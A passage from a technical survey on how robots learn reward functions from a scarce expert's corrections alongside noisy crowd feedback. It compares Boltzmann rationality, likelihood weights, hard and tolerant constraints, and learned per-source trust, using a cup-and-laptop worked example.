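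Mehta and Losey first tested the method on simulated people who gave six inputs. Regret, the true reward the robot loses by following its learned path instead of the best one, was lower with two inputs of each kind than with six of one kind or three each of two kinds. Fifteen participants then taught a real robot arm, in three groups of five with one task per group. The method had lower regret than all three of the other methods tested, which also learned without features, on one task, and lower regret than two of the three on each of the other tasks. In another simulation, with one demonstration and 19 corrections, learners that already had the right features did as well as the network or better, but the network usually did better when a feature was missing.

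All the feedback in these experiments came from one person at a time. The results support pooling different kinds of input, but none of the experiments tests a scarce expert against a large crowd.

An older approach uses each source of feedback for a different purpose. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) uses demonstrations to form a rough prior over reward functions, then refines the estimate by having the person compare pairs of paths. The prior keeps the robot from asking about reward functions that the demonstrations have already made unlikely. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) developed this into a general method that also chooses questions people can answer easily. Mehta and Losey cite a theorem from that work to justify collecting demonstrations before the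 robot asks anything. The approach suits an expert with little time, since her few inputs identify a region of likely reward functions and feedback that is easier to get settles the details. The prior is soft, though, so enough comparisons can still move the estimate out of that region.

Later projects have widened the range of inputs. Metz and colleagues write six kinds of feedback as choices of this sort, including numerical ratings and descriptions of good behaviour. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, uses 876 corrections from 120 people, far more than the earlier experiments had. Wang keeps only the safe claim that the corrected path is better than the one it replaced, and adds evidence from timing. If a person steps in, the robot's behaviour had probably been getting worse just beforehand. Comparisons with the replaced path were particularly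 good for working out the person's goal, and comparisons within the period before the correction were good for predicting when people would intervene. Using both kinds of comparison worked well on each task, even for people who were not in the training data.

### Where the weights come from

Each of these methods needs a weight for each source of evidence, and most designers simply choose one. Bajcsy and colleagues fix α. Wang averages the evidence from timing and from the corrected path with equal weights. Mehta and Losey treat all kinds of feedback as equally important and control the balance through the number of comparisons they generate for each. Generating more distorted copies of each correction has much the same effect as raising its likelihood weight w, although the person never saw or rejected those copies.

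Another option is to measure reliability directly. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) give people a reward function and ask for feedback that serves it. They then fit a separate β for each type of feedback, choosing the value that makes the responses most probable. In their simulated gridworlds, the robot first saw 20 responses, five for each of four known reward functions, and then five responses about a reward function it had to infer. When the simulated person was very noisy, the calibrated β led to much lower regret than the common default of β = 1. It performed about as well as the true β.

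Setting β too high did a lot of damage, while setting it too low did little. Suppose the person picks an option that is truly 1 point worse than the best one. Under the true reward function, the probability of that choice is at most e^(−β), which is 37% at β = 1 but 0.005% at β = 10. A robot with too high a β therefore nearly rules out the true reward function after one mistake, whereas one with too low a β just takes longer to become confident. For this reason, Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who are unsure to err on the low side. A hard constraint is equivalent to an infinite β, the largest possible overestimate, so this is probably the best argument against hard constraints in this literature.

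They also offer a proof that a low β does no harm when the person never errs, but it can't be right in general. The proof relies on the true reward function remaining a best fit to her choices at any finite β. If candidate A is true and the expert correctly pushes the arm onto the detour, a reward function with twice A's laptop penalty makes the detour win by 3 points instead of 1, so it fits the push better than A does. At a finite β, the best-fitting reward function tends to exaggerate whatever the expert corrected.

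Calibrating β helped with some systematic biases as well as with random noise. It reduced regret for simulated people who were short-sighted or who fixated on extreme moments, but not for people who were too optimistic about what would happen. In a study where seven real people gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls, calibration improved learning from the demonstrations. It made little difference to learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. So a source that sounds expert, such as a full demonstration, may deserve a lower β than a simple choice between two clips. Ghosal and colleagues tested demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops but not physical pushes, so their β values can't be assumed to apply to corrections of a robot arm.

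Calibrating β is a particular problem when the expert is good. Suppose an expert with β = 4 answers 20 two-way questions, each with a gap of 1 point. She has about a 70% chance of getting all 20 right. If she does, a higher β always fits her answers better, so the best-fitting value is infinite, and the designer is back to a hard constraint because the sample was small. A prior or cap on β prevents this, but the designer is then partly choosing β by hand again.

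Finally, the robot can fit β and the reward function together from its ordinary feedback. Since doubling θ and halving β leaves the likelihood unchanged, the robot can learn only how reliable the sources are relative to one another. With few expert inputs, even that ratio is uncertain, and it depends on a reward function that may come mostly from the crowd's data.

### Raising β and raising w

A designer who trusts the expert can raise the expert's β or multiply the expert's log-likelihood by w. The two changes are equivalent in Bajcsy and colleagues' update, where the approximate log-likelihood is linear in θ and either change only increases the step size α. They behave very differently in the full Boltzmann model.

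If we fix the weight on length at −1 in the cup example, the only unknown is p, the penalty for each unit of path above the laptop. The short path scores −4 − 2p and the detour scores −5. The expert pushes the arm onto the detour, which is right if p is at least 0.5. On another day, a box blocks the detour and the arm starts along an 8-unit path that avoids the laptop. The expert pushes it back onto the short path, which is right if p is at most 2. Treated as hard constraints, her two pushes restrict p to between 0.5 and 2.

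Let the robot consider four values of p, equally likely at first. The crowd's comparisons favour small penalties, by 3 nats for each step down the list. On its own the crowd would give p = 0.25 a probability of 95%. Adding the expert's two pushes gives these beliefs:

| Expert's β and w | p = 0.25 | p = 0.75 | p = 1.25 | p = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 4, w = 1 | 72.0% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
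| β = 400, w = 1 | under 0.1% | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| β = 4, w = 10 | under 0.1% | 85.4% | 14.4% | 0.2% |
| β = 4, w = 100 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

At β = 4 and w = 1, the crowd's preferred value is not ruled out, even though it contradicts the first push. Raising β to 400 rules it out. The other three values all make both pushes almost certain, so the expert's likelihood is nearly the same for each, and the crowd's preference for small penalties determines the choice of 0.75. A hard constraint behaves the same way when other feedback is used to choose among the reward functions that satisfy it.

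Raising w to 100 also eliminates 0.25, but it overrides the crowd's data on whether p is 0.75 or 1.25, a question the expert never addressed. Both values agree with everything she did, though by different margins. At p = 1.25 each push improves the path by 1.5 points, while at p = 0.75 the first push improves it by only 0.5. An expert with β = 4 would make a push like that 88% of the time, so seeing one is no surprise. A weight of 100 treats it as a hundred separate pushes without a single slip, which would happen about three times in a million if p were 0.75. The robot therefore becomes almost certain that p is 1.25 because it counts pushes the expert never made.

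If the robot had only the first push to learn from, a large enough w would make it infer the largest penalty it can represent, because larger penalties always fit that push slightly better. It would then take unreasonably long detours around laptops.

A moderate w does no such harm, as the third row shows. In this example, 1.25 overtakes 0.75 once w passes about 25. But that threshold doubles if the crowd supplies twice as much data, so the designer would have to reset w whenever the amount of feedback changed. The effect of a high β inside the feasible set doesn't depend on the crowd's size. So if a supporter of weighting means that the expert is rarely wrong, they should raise β. Raising w makes sense only if each recorded input represents many independent ones.

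### When the expert's inputs conflict

Suppose the expert makes the first push correctly on three runs. On a fourth, the arm is following a detour only 4.5 units long, and she accidentally knocks it back onto the short path. Treated as a hard constraint, that push requires p to be at most 0.25, while her earlier pushes require it to be at least 0.5. No value of p satisfies both, so the feasible set is empty.

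The weighted design still returns an answer in the limit of large β or large w. As β grows, the probability of her inputs falls towards zero under every candidate, but at different rates. Each contradicted push lowers the log-likelihood by β times the number of points by which it made the path worse, so the design picks the candidate with the smallest total loss. Those totals are 1.5 points for p = 0.25, 1 for 0.75, 2 for 1.25 and 3 for 1.75. Raising w at β = 4 favours the candidate with the smallest total misfit in nats, and those totals are 7.1, 4.4, 8.0 and 12.0. The design picks 0.75 in both limits, and the three good pushes outweigh the accident.

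They won't always agree, because the w limit also penalises candidates that fit a push only narrowly. Both depend on the size of the errors as well as their number, so one violent slip can outweigh several gentle, correct pushes. The designer also loses the warning that an empty set would have given. She can restore it by having the robot report the misfit of its best candidate. In this example, that misfit rises from almost zero before the accident to 4.4 nats after it.

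## The case for constraints that tolerate some error

With hard constraints, one accidental knock can empty the feasible set, and with a Boltzmann likelihood, one violent knock can outweigh several gentle, correct pushes. Supporters of tolerant constraints want to limit the effect of any single input, which neither design does. They agree that an expert's corrections should take priority over the crowd's opinions, but they expect a few corrections to be wrong, so they decide in advance how much error to allow. They can set a penalty for each violation, a maximum loss of reward, a cap on the evidence from one input, or a maximum share of false inputs. These options behave quite differently, especially when the expert has given only four pushes.

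### A price for each violation

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted outdoor robots to learn from example routes which terrain to avoid. In slightly simplified form, their method chooses the weights θ that

minimise ½‖θ‖² + C · Σ ζᵢ

subject to θ · Φ(expert's path i) + ζᵢ ≥ θ · Φ(ξ) + L(ξ), for every example i and every path ξ

L(ξ) is the margin by which the expert's path must beat path ξ. It could be the number of places that ξ visits and the expert's path doesn't, so it is larger for paths that differ more from the expert's. The slack variable ζᵢ is the amount by which the weights fall short of this margin on example i, and C is the penalty per unit of slack. If C is high enough, the learned weights satisfy every constraint whenever that is possible. If no weights can satisfy them all, the method still returns an answer.

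The four pushes that emptied the feasible set show the effect of C, the weight on slack. Three pushes onto the detour required the laptop penalty p to be at least 0.5, and an accidental knock back onto the short path required it to be at most 0.25. If the path the arm is pushed onto must now outscore the other by 1 point, and the length weight stays at −1, each push onto the detour needs a slack of 2 − 2p until p reaches 1, and the accidental knock needs 0.5 + 2p. For any C of 0.25 or more, the best answer is p = 1, which gives the three detour pushes their full margin and leaves the accidental knock unsatisfied. At C = 0.1 the answer is p = 0.4, and the arm goes back over the laptop although three of the four pushes were onto the detour. The term ½‖θ‖² pulls every weight towards zero, so a low C lets the robot ignore the expert.

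Slack has one clear advantage over a large likelihood weight, which can drive the laptop penalty up without limit. A slack variable falls to zero once the push meets its required margin, so in the example the solution stays at p = 1 however heavily slack is penalized.

Ratliff and colleagues also describe an online version, in which the robot plans a path, sees a correction and adjusts its weights by the difference in features between the expert's path and its own. This is close to the update rule of Bajcsy and colleagues, except that in Ratliff and colleagues' version the robot plans its path with the margin added and the weights shrink a little at every step.

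The penalty on slack doesn't cap the damage from a large mistake, because slack grows with the size of the violation. Ratliff and colleagues squared the slacks in their experiments, which makes this problem worse. With squared slacks and a high penalty weight, the same accident would pull p from 1 down to about 0.69. The method also allows a separate multiplier for each example, which Ratliff and colleagues used to adjust for path length. A designer could instead use it to penalize contradicting the expert more than contradicting a crowd rater. Even then, many lightly penalized violations can add up to a larger total penalty than one heavily penalized violation.

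### A limit on how far the expert falls short

Some designers may know roughly how good a person is at the task. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, give the example of a racing team that can watch professionals, test drivers and young talents. They assume that one driver is optimal, so her driving gives the usual hard inequalities. For every weaker driver i, the team states a bound sᵢ on how much worse that driver is:

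V(optimal driver) − V(driver i) ≤ sᵢ, in every state

V is the expected discounted reward from that state onwards, calculated with the reward function being tested. If the difference exceeds the bound in any state, the team discards that reward function.

Adding a driver who makes mistakes can shrink the feasible set considerably. In one of their examples, the only real choice is between two actions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The optimal driver takes the first action, which shows only that its reward is at least as high as the other's. A weaker driver takes the second. If her bound is 0.1, the two rewards can differ by at most 0.1, and only 19% of the feasible set remains. A weaker driver would add nothing if she behaved exactly like the optimal one or if her bound were very loose.

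This scheme allows the optimal driver no error, so the expert's inputs are still hard constraints. It could suit a robot with one trusted expert and a crowd of known quality. A designer who also wants to allow for the expert's mistakes can bound her error in the same way. The robot would then keep every reward function under which her push is at most s worse than the best possible push.

Allowing a shortfall of up to s accommodates the expert who pushed too gently and left the cup on a path 4.5 units long, with 1 unit above the laptop. Under candidate A, that path scores half a point less than the full detour, so s = 0.5 keeps A. Under candidate B, it scores −4.5, half a point less than the short path's −4, so the same bound also keeps B. The robot no longer rules out the true reward function, but it also learns nothing about which candidate is right. A full push onto the detour would still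 separate them, because its shortfall is 0 under A but 1 under B, which exceeds the bound.

The bound also depends on the scale of the reward. If the robot divides every weight by ten, every shortfall falls by the same factor, and the zero reward satisfies any bound. Before estimating how many points the expert might lose, a designer has to fix the scale, for example by setting the length weight at −1.

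### A floor under the likelihood

A tolerant design can also keep the probabilistic form. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained agents on people's comparisons of short clips and assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. In the plain Boltzmann model, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between two clips grows. Christiano and colleagues thought that real raters keep a constant chance of error however obvious the answer is. With m options and a share η of random answers, the likelihood becomes

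P(c | r) = (1 − η) · P_Boltzmann(c | r) + η/m

For two options and η = 0.1, this probability always lies between 0.05 and 0.95. One answer can therefore provide at most log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 nats of evidence, or odds of 19 to 1.

With β = 4, the expert's push onto the detour provides 4 nats in favour of A over B without the floor and 2.6 with it. The floor matters far more at a high β. At β = 400, the same push would provide 400 nats without the floor but only 2.9 with it. A designer can therefore treat the expert as almost perfectly discerning without letting one mistake decide the outcome. Three good pushes provide up to 8.8 nats, and a single good push can cancel a bad one.

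A very high β combined with a floor also changes how the robot handles conflicting inputs. Each clearly contradicted push lowers a candidate's log-likelihood by about 2.9 nats, whether it was a light touch or a violent knock, so the likelihood depends only on the number of contradictions. Of the four values of p considered earlier, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 each contradict only the accident, while 0.25 contradicts all three good pushes. The robot rejects 0.25 and uses the remaining evidence to choose among the others.

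The cap of 2.9 nats applies to a choice between two paths. If the designer models a correction as a choice among 100 possible pushes, the floor on each push's probability is only 0.1%, and the cap rises to 6.8 nats. The designer's list of possible pushes therefore affects how much weight the robot can give the expert's correction, even though she never saw that list.

Choosing η is also difficult. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues didn't explain their choice of 10%, and describes a version that fits the share of random answers to the data. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) cites an earlier study in which people got 12% to 37% of comparisons wrong. If all of those errors were random slips, the cap would be 2.0 nats at 12% and 0.5 nats at 37%, but some were probably close calls, which β already covers. When an expert gives few inputs,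 the data may not help much, because fitting η to a short, faultless trial has the same problem as fitting β.

### Voting within a batch

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, also count contradictions, but they use the count to discard reward functions outright. Jin, who developed the directional cutting method, is one of the researchers. The earlier method needed a reward that was linear in its weights, while this one works with neural networks. The feedback consists of comparisons, which arrive in batches of N labels. For each candidate θ, the robot counts its votes:

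V(θ) = number of labels in the batch for which r(preferred clip) ≥ r(rejected clip) under θ

A version with no tolerance keeps only the candidate reward functions with all N votes. If even one label in the batch is false, the true reward function loses that vote, and the robot discards the function for good (Lemma 5.1 in the paper).

To prevent this, the designer sets a conservativeness level γ, the largest share of false labels to expect in any one batch. (It has nothing to do with the discount factor.) The robot then keeps every candidate for which

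V(θ) ≥ ⌊(1 − γ)N⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With ten labels and γ = 0.2, a candidate has to agree with at least eight. Lemma 5.2 states that the true reward function now survives every batch, provided it was in the hypothesis space to begin with. The proof is short. If no more than a share γ of the labels are false, at least ⌊(1 − γ)N⌋ are true, and the true reward function agrees with all of those. The robot never has to work out which labels were false. The lemma promises survival "regardless of false human preference", but the proof needs every batch to stay within its allowance.

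Xie and colleagues illustrate the idea with a picture of three labels, one of them false. Each label corresponds to a curve that divides the space of reward functions, and counts as a vote for one side. The region with three votes excludes the true reward function because of the false label. Setting γ = 1/3 lowers the threshold to two votes, which adds the neighbouring regions, one of which contains the true reward function.

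The cup example shows the same thing in one dimension. Suppose the true laptop penalty is p = 1, and the hypothesis space runs from 0 to 4. The expert correctly prefers the 5-unit detour to the short path, which requires p ≥ 0.5, and the short path to an 8-unit detour, which requires p ≤ 2. She then mistakenly prefers a 7-unit detour to the short path, which requires p ≥ 1.5.

| Laptop penalty p | Votes | Kept with threshold 3 | Kept with threshold 2 |
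|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1 | No | No |
| 0.5 to 1.5 (contains the truth) | 2 | No | Yes |
| 1.5 to 2 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 2 | 2 | No | Yes |

The lower threshold keeps the true value but also readmits every value from 2 to 4. The expert had correctly excluded those values, but with one error allowed, the robot can't rule out that her second answer was the mistake.

Each label rules out fewer reward functions when the robot allows for errors, so it helps to choose the questions well. Xie and colleagues keep 16 neural networks as a sample of the surviving reward functions and ask only about pairs of clips on which the networks disagree. At the usual setting, at least five of the 16 must disagree with the rest. Xie and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of questions the robot needs, but only for a teacher who makes no errors.

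Nobody can map out the feasible set of a large neural network, so the robot uses 16 networks to search for members of it. It trains each one on a smooth approximation of the vote count, discards any that fail the exact count, and replaces them with slightly altered copies of networks that pass. Lemma 5.2 guarantees that the true reward function stays in the feasible set, but not that any of the 16 networks comes close to that function.

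### Results with a simulated teacher

There was good reason to expect false labels to hurt ordinary methods. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with simulated teachers whose answers flip with a set probability. Xie and colleagues report that PEBBLE, a standard method, lost up to 20% of its performance on that benchmark when 10% of the labels were wrong.

For their own tests, Xie and colleagues used a program that ranked clips by the true reward and then flipped a random selection of the labels in each batch. They compared batch cutting with a learner adapted from PEBBLE, which fits three networks to all the labels with the Bradley-Terry model, the two-option case of the Boltzmann model. The tasks included swinging up a pole on a cart (Cartpole), making a two-legged figure walk (Walker) and getting a humanoid to stand up. These are average scores under the true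 reward over five runs, and higher is better:

| Task and learner | No false labels | 10% false | 20% false | 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, Bradley-Terry | 143.3 | 101.4 | 52.3 | 42.8 |
| Cartpole, batch cutting | 137.8 | 137.0 | 130.7 | 111.3 |
| Walker, Bradley-Terry | 444.4 | 421.2 | 401.8 | 277.0 |
| Walker, batch cutting | 459.4 | 441.4 | 447.1 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid, Bradley-Terry | 107.0 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 69.3 |
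| Humanoid, batch cutting | 134.7 | 148.0 | 117.9 | 106.5 |

With no false labels, batch cutting and the Bradley-Terry learner had close scores on Cartpole and Walker. With 30% false labels, batch cutting scored 19% lower on Cartpole and 9% lower on Walker than it had with none, while the Bradley-Terry learner scored 70% lower on Cartpole and 38% lower on Walker. A planner that knew the true reward scored 148.6 on Cartpole, 472.9 on Walker and 210.1 on Humanoid.

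The case is less clear on harder tasks. Batch cutting was ahead on Humanoid even with clean labels, though the scores varied a lot between runs. On a simulated four-legged robot that had to stand on its hind legs, batch cutting scored −44 against −62 with clean labels and −76 against −101 with false ones. Much of that lead can't come from tolerating errors, since batch cutting also led when the labels had no errors. The two learners also used different numbers of networks and trained them to do different things.

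A further test on Walker isolates the effect of tolerance better because only γ changed. Xie and colleagues fixed the share of false labels at 20% and tried a tolerance γ of 0, 10%, 20% and 30%. Performance dropped significantly with γ = 0, but raising γ to 30%, above the true error rate, had little effect. So a designer may not need to know the error rate exactly, at least if the guess is slightly too high. However, Xie and colleagues expect a higher γ to require more questions in general, since each batch then removes less.

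The main experiments, however, used a γ equal to the true error rate, which no designer would know. The flipped labels in each batch also seem to have stayed within the allowance, as the lemma requires. If each label instead had an independent 20% chance of being false, a batch of ten would contain three or more false labels 32% of the time. With γ = 0.2, the true reward function could then be ruled out in the first few batches, although a similar one might survive and still produce good behaviour.

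Random flips are also the easiest errors to outvote. An expert who repeats one mistake can make a whole batch wrong in the same direction. The Bradley-Terry learner had no error floor, so the experiments don't show whether discarding candidates by vote works better than capping the evidence from each label.

### Four pushes are a small batch

The labels in these experiments were many comparisons from a single simulated teacher. The Walker runs used 800 labels when all were true and 1,200 when 20% were false, whereas an expert with little time might give five corrections. Each correction implies the same kind of inequality as a comparison, so a designer could put the corrections in a separate batch and use the crowd's labels only to choose among the reward functions that this batch doesn't rule out.

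This works well for the three good pushes and the accident. With γ = 0.25, a candidate needs three votes out of four, and every p of at least 0.5 gets them. The robot ends up with the same set it would have had without the accident.

But suppose the fourth push was correct. The expert again pushes the arm onto the detour three times, then pushes it off the 8-unit detour onto the short path. That last push requires p to be at most 2. Values above 2 still get three votes out of four, so the robot keeps them and may go on taking the detour she pushed it away from. Any correction she makes only once can look like a mistake. If a batch has only one correction, any γ above zero rounds the threshold down to zero votes, so the correction removes nothing.

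The expert can solve the problem by repeating her corrections, but this takes more of her time. If she makes each of the two corrections twice, the threshold of three votes rules out both p below 0.5 and p above 2. If one of the four might really be false, she needs more repeats. An error floor makes better use of a correction she gives only once. Her push off the 8-unit detour would still provide up to 2.9 nats against penalties above 2, but a large enough crowd could overturn it.

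## Whether abundant noisy feedback can outvote the expert

In the cup example, the expert's three pushes provide 12 nats of evidence for candidate A, which penalises carrying the cup over the laptop. Suppose crowd raters supply 1,000 labels, 600 for the short path and 400 for the detour. Each label adds 0.1 nats of evidence for the candidate it favours, so the surplus of 200 labels gives candidate B 20 nats. B now leads by 8 nats, or odds of about 3,000 to 1, and the robot goes back to carrying the cup over the laptop.

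If the designer multiplies the expert's log-likelihood by w, the evidence for A is 12w nats against 20 for B, so A wins when w is above 1.67. With 10,000 labels and the same split, the evidence for B is 200 nats and w must exceed 16.7.

### How the required weight grows

Let E be the total evidence from the expert in nats, N the number of crowd labels, q the share of them that favour B, and u the evidence in one label. The expert prevails if

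w · E > N · (2q − 1) · u

The left side stays the same as labels arrive and the right side grows with N, so the crowd eventually outvotes the expert at any fixed w. A weight that grows in proportion to N can prevent this indefinitely. In the example, w = N/600 exactly balances a 60–40 crowd, and any w above N/120 outweighs even a unanimous one. If the weight grows more slowly than N, the crowd still wins eventually. For example, if w is the square root of N, the 60–40 crowd wins after 360,000 labels.

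The same arithmetic covers the other ways of treating the three pushes:

| Treatment of the three pushes | Labels at which a 60–40 crowd draws level |
|---|---|
| β = 4, w = 1 | 600 |
| β = 4, w = 10 | 6,000 |
| β = 400, w = 1 | 60,000 |
| β = 400 with a 10% error floor | About 440 |
| Hard constraint | Never |

No amount of crowd feedback can overturn the hard constraint, because it has already ruled B out. The error floor limits the damage from an expert's mistake, but it also makes her easiest to outvote. A similar floor on the crowd's labels wouldn't offset this, because each label already provides far less evidence than the floor would allow.

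### Random errors and shared errors

Random noise alone almost never produces a 60–40 split against the truth. If A is the true reward function and the raters behave as the model assumes, 52.5% of them pick the detour. On average, 1,000 labels then favor A by 5 nats and 10,000 favor it by 50, so a larger crowd helps the expert. If the raters flipped coins instead, one side would typically lead by about 32 labels out of 1,000, or 3 nats of evidence. This lead would grow only with the square root of the number of labels, to about 10 nats at 10,000 labels, compared with 200 for a 60–40 split. The chance that 1,000 coin flips produce 600 or more for the short path is below one in a billion.

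A split like that needs a common cause, such as a camera angle that hides the laptop, making the short path look better. The expert could also be wrong, and the counts alone don't show which explanation is correct.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, found a similar contrast in simulation, using a learner that also estimates how far to trust each source. With two reliable experts and three who answered at random, a walking robot did badly after 500 comparisons but well after 3,000 to 5,000, because the random errors averaged out. Extra comparisons didn't bring the same improvement when experts who systematically preferred the worse option dominated the group.

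### What a hard constraint leaves to the crowd

A hard constraint protects the expert only on the questions her corrections addressed. Suppose the reward also has a weight on the arm's speed, and her pushes moved the arm around the laptop without changing how fast it went. The resulting inequality doesn't contain the speed weight, so the crowd alone sets it. If the raters watched the clips in slow motion, they may all prefer an arm that moves too fast. Raising w doesn't help either, because the expert's pushes are equally probable under every speed weight.

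The crowd also has influence on the question the expert did address. Let p again be the penalty per unit of path above the laptop, with the length weight fixed at −1. The expert pushes the arm off the short path onto a detour 4.8 units long, which requires p to be at least 0.4. The crowd favours p = 0.1, and its likelihood is a bell curve around that value that narrows as labels arrive:

P(crowd's labels | p) ∝ exp(−N(p − 0.1)²/18)

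The constraint removes everything below 0.4 and leaves the upper tail of the curve. If all values of p were equally likely at first, the robot's belief is then:

| Crowd labels | Average p | 95% of the belief lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.4 and 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.4 and 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.403 | 0.4 and 0.409 |

The crowd's feedback can't make the robot contradict the correction, but it can concentrate the robot's belief on the smallest penalty the correction allows, p = 0.4. At that penalty the short path and the 4.8-unit detour tie, so a tiny error in measuring the path can send the arm back over the laptop. If the true penalty is 1, the expert would want the robot to take any detour shorter than 6 units, but the robot goes over the laptop whenever the detour is longer than 4.8.

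A Boltzmann likelihood reduces the pile-up slightly. At p = 0.4 the two paths tie, so the expert would push the arm onto the detour only half the time, compared with 99% of the time at p = 1. Three such pushes provide about 2 nats in favour of p = 1 over p = 0.4, but 100 crowd labels provide 4 nats in the opposite direction. The designer could instead require the detour to win by a full point, as in the margin methods, but the belief would then pile up at the new boundary of 0.9.

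### Choosing a reward function inside the feasible set

When many reward functions satisfy the expert's constraints, the designer needs a rule for choosing among them. According to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most methods, including the most popular ones, take an arbitrary member of the feasible set and act as if it were the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli propose a worst-case rule instead. The designer first states what the robot has to output, such as a plan, and how much it loses by outputting x when the true reward is r. The robot then chooses the x that minimises the largest loss over the feasible set:

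min over x of [ max over r in the feasible set of loss(r, x) ]

Suppose the expert has also pushed the arm off an 8-unit detour onto the short path, so that p lies between 0.4 and 2. In a new room, the robot must choose between a similar short path over a laptop and a detour of some other length. With p = 0.4, the value the crowd favours, it accepts detours up to 4.8 units. If p is really 2, it can lose as much as 3.2 points by rejecting longer detours. With the midpoint, p = 1.2, it accepts detours up to 6.4 units and can lose at most 1.6 points, whichever end of the range is true. The worst-case rule gives the same cut-off as the midpoint here because there is only one unknown weight and two paths to choose from.

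Lazzati and Metelli's own example also shows a factor of two. A simulated person called Alice assigns values to balls, squares and triangles along a road, and the learner estimates how strongly she prefers always steering right to always steering left, for which the true figure is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible set still ranges from −0.62 to 1.02, so it remains unclear which policy she prefers. The worst-case rule gives the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary member of the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

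If the robot must output a reward function instead of a plan or a number, the choice that minimizes the worst-case error is the point whose greatest distance from any member of the feasible set is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli call this the Chebyshev centre and note that it can lie outside the feasible set. With linear constraints and straight-line distance, it stays inside.

Both the midpoint and the worst-case rule depend on the outer limits of the set. Without the push off the 8-unit detour, the upper limit on p is whatever the designer put in the starting box. If that is 4, the midpoint is 2.2 and the robot accepts detours of up to 8.4 units. If it is 100, the robot accepts detours of more than 100 units to avoid 2 units of laptop. The crowd's opinion, unlike an arbitrary starting limit, is at least evidence about what people want.

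Still, there is good reason to distrust the crowd on p, because the expert ruled out its favourite value, 0.1. If she is right, the raters share some error about laptops, and that error probably also affects their preference for 0.4 over 1. It seems reasonable to let the crowd set each weight for which its favourite value satisfies the constraints, and to use the midpoint or the worst-case rule for the others. A designer could also use Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm to calculate the largest possible loss from the crowd's choice, and go back to the expert if that loss is too high. However, the algorithm covers only comparisons between two policies and assumes that every constraint is true.

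### Learning how far to trust each source

A designer might let the robot estimate each source's reliability from the data instead of setting the weights by hand. A shared bias makes this less effective, because raters who make the same mistake agree with each other and so look reliable. Suppose the robot fits the crowd's β separately under each candidate. Under B, the 60–40 split fits best with β = 0.41. Under A, most raters picked the worse path, so if β can't be negative, the best fit is β = 0, which treats them as guessing at random. The log-likelihood of the 1,000 labels is then 20 nats higher under B. This margin still exceeds the expert's 12 nats and still grows in proportion to N.

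Hosseini and colleagues keep the two-option Boltzmann formula but replace β with a separate trust value αₖ for each source k, which can be negative. The robot learns the reward and every αₖ together. It trusts a source if αₖ is positive, ignores it if αₖ is near zero, and reverses its answers if αₖ is negative, so even a consistently wrong source becomes useful.

The data can't determine the signs of the reward function and trust values, because reversing all of them together leaves every probability the same. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with a reward of zero and equal trust in every source. The first update then follows the larger group. Sources that agree with the resulting reward gain trust, and the robot learns to reverse the feedback from those that disagree.

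They tested this with simulated experts who each labelled 256 pairs of trajectories, with 200 runs for each mixture:

| Experts | Runs that found the correct reward direction |
|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% |

In tests of all 66 possible mixtures of ten reliable, random and adversarial experts, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones. It did about as well as chance when their numbers were equal, and it learned the reversed reward when adversarial experts were in the majority. The initial reward also mattered a lot. When it was large and random, the method found the correct direction in only 36% of runs with three reliable experts and one adversarial one.

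The gains can be large when most experts are reliable. In a simulated task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, the method succeeded about 85% of the time with three reliable experts and one adversarial one. The best of the other preference-based methods tested succeeded roughly half as often, and the success rate of PEBBLE, which treats all sources alike, stayed near zero.

A single expert who disagrees with many raters with a shared bias is in the minority. If the labels all concern the laptop, the robot would settle on B, learn a negative trust value for the expert, and treat each push away from the laptop as evidence for going over it, which is worse than ignoring her.

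The designer can avoid this by fixing the expert's trust value as positive and letting the robot learn only the crowd's. In the cup example, the two candidates' gaps are equal and opposite, so A with a reversed crowd explains the 1,000 labels exactly as well as B with a sincere one. The labels then favour neither candidate, and the expert's 12 nats put A ahead however large the crowd is. If the designer thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that a crowd is reversed, A's lead shrinks by 6.9 nats, but A still wins by about 160 to 1.

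This solution is fragile because real raters judge many things besides laptops. If they are right about path length and tilt, a negative trust value fits their labels badly, so the robot would infer that the crowd is reliable and the expert is mistaken. A single number can't describe raters who are right about everything except laptops. Hosseini and colleagues leave external reference points and trust that varies with the situation to future work.

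An earlier method had a reference point of this kind. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) trained a program to play a small version of Pac-Man with advice from eight simulated trainers, who were right between 20% and 90% of the time. The program's estimates of their reliability converged on the true values. In tests with one trainer, advice that was right 20% of the time helped about as much as advice that was right 80% of the time, because the program learned to reverse it. But the program also received the game's real score, an independent check on the trainers that is not available to a robot that has to learn its reward from people.

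### Using trusted labels to weight the rest

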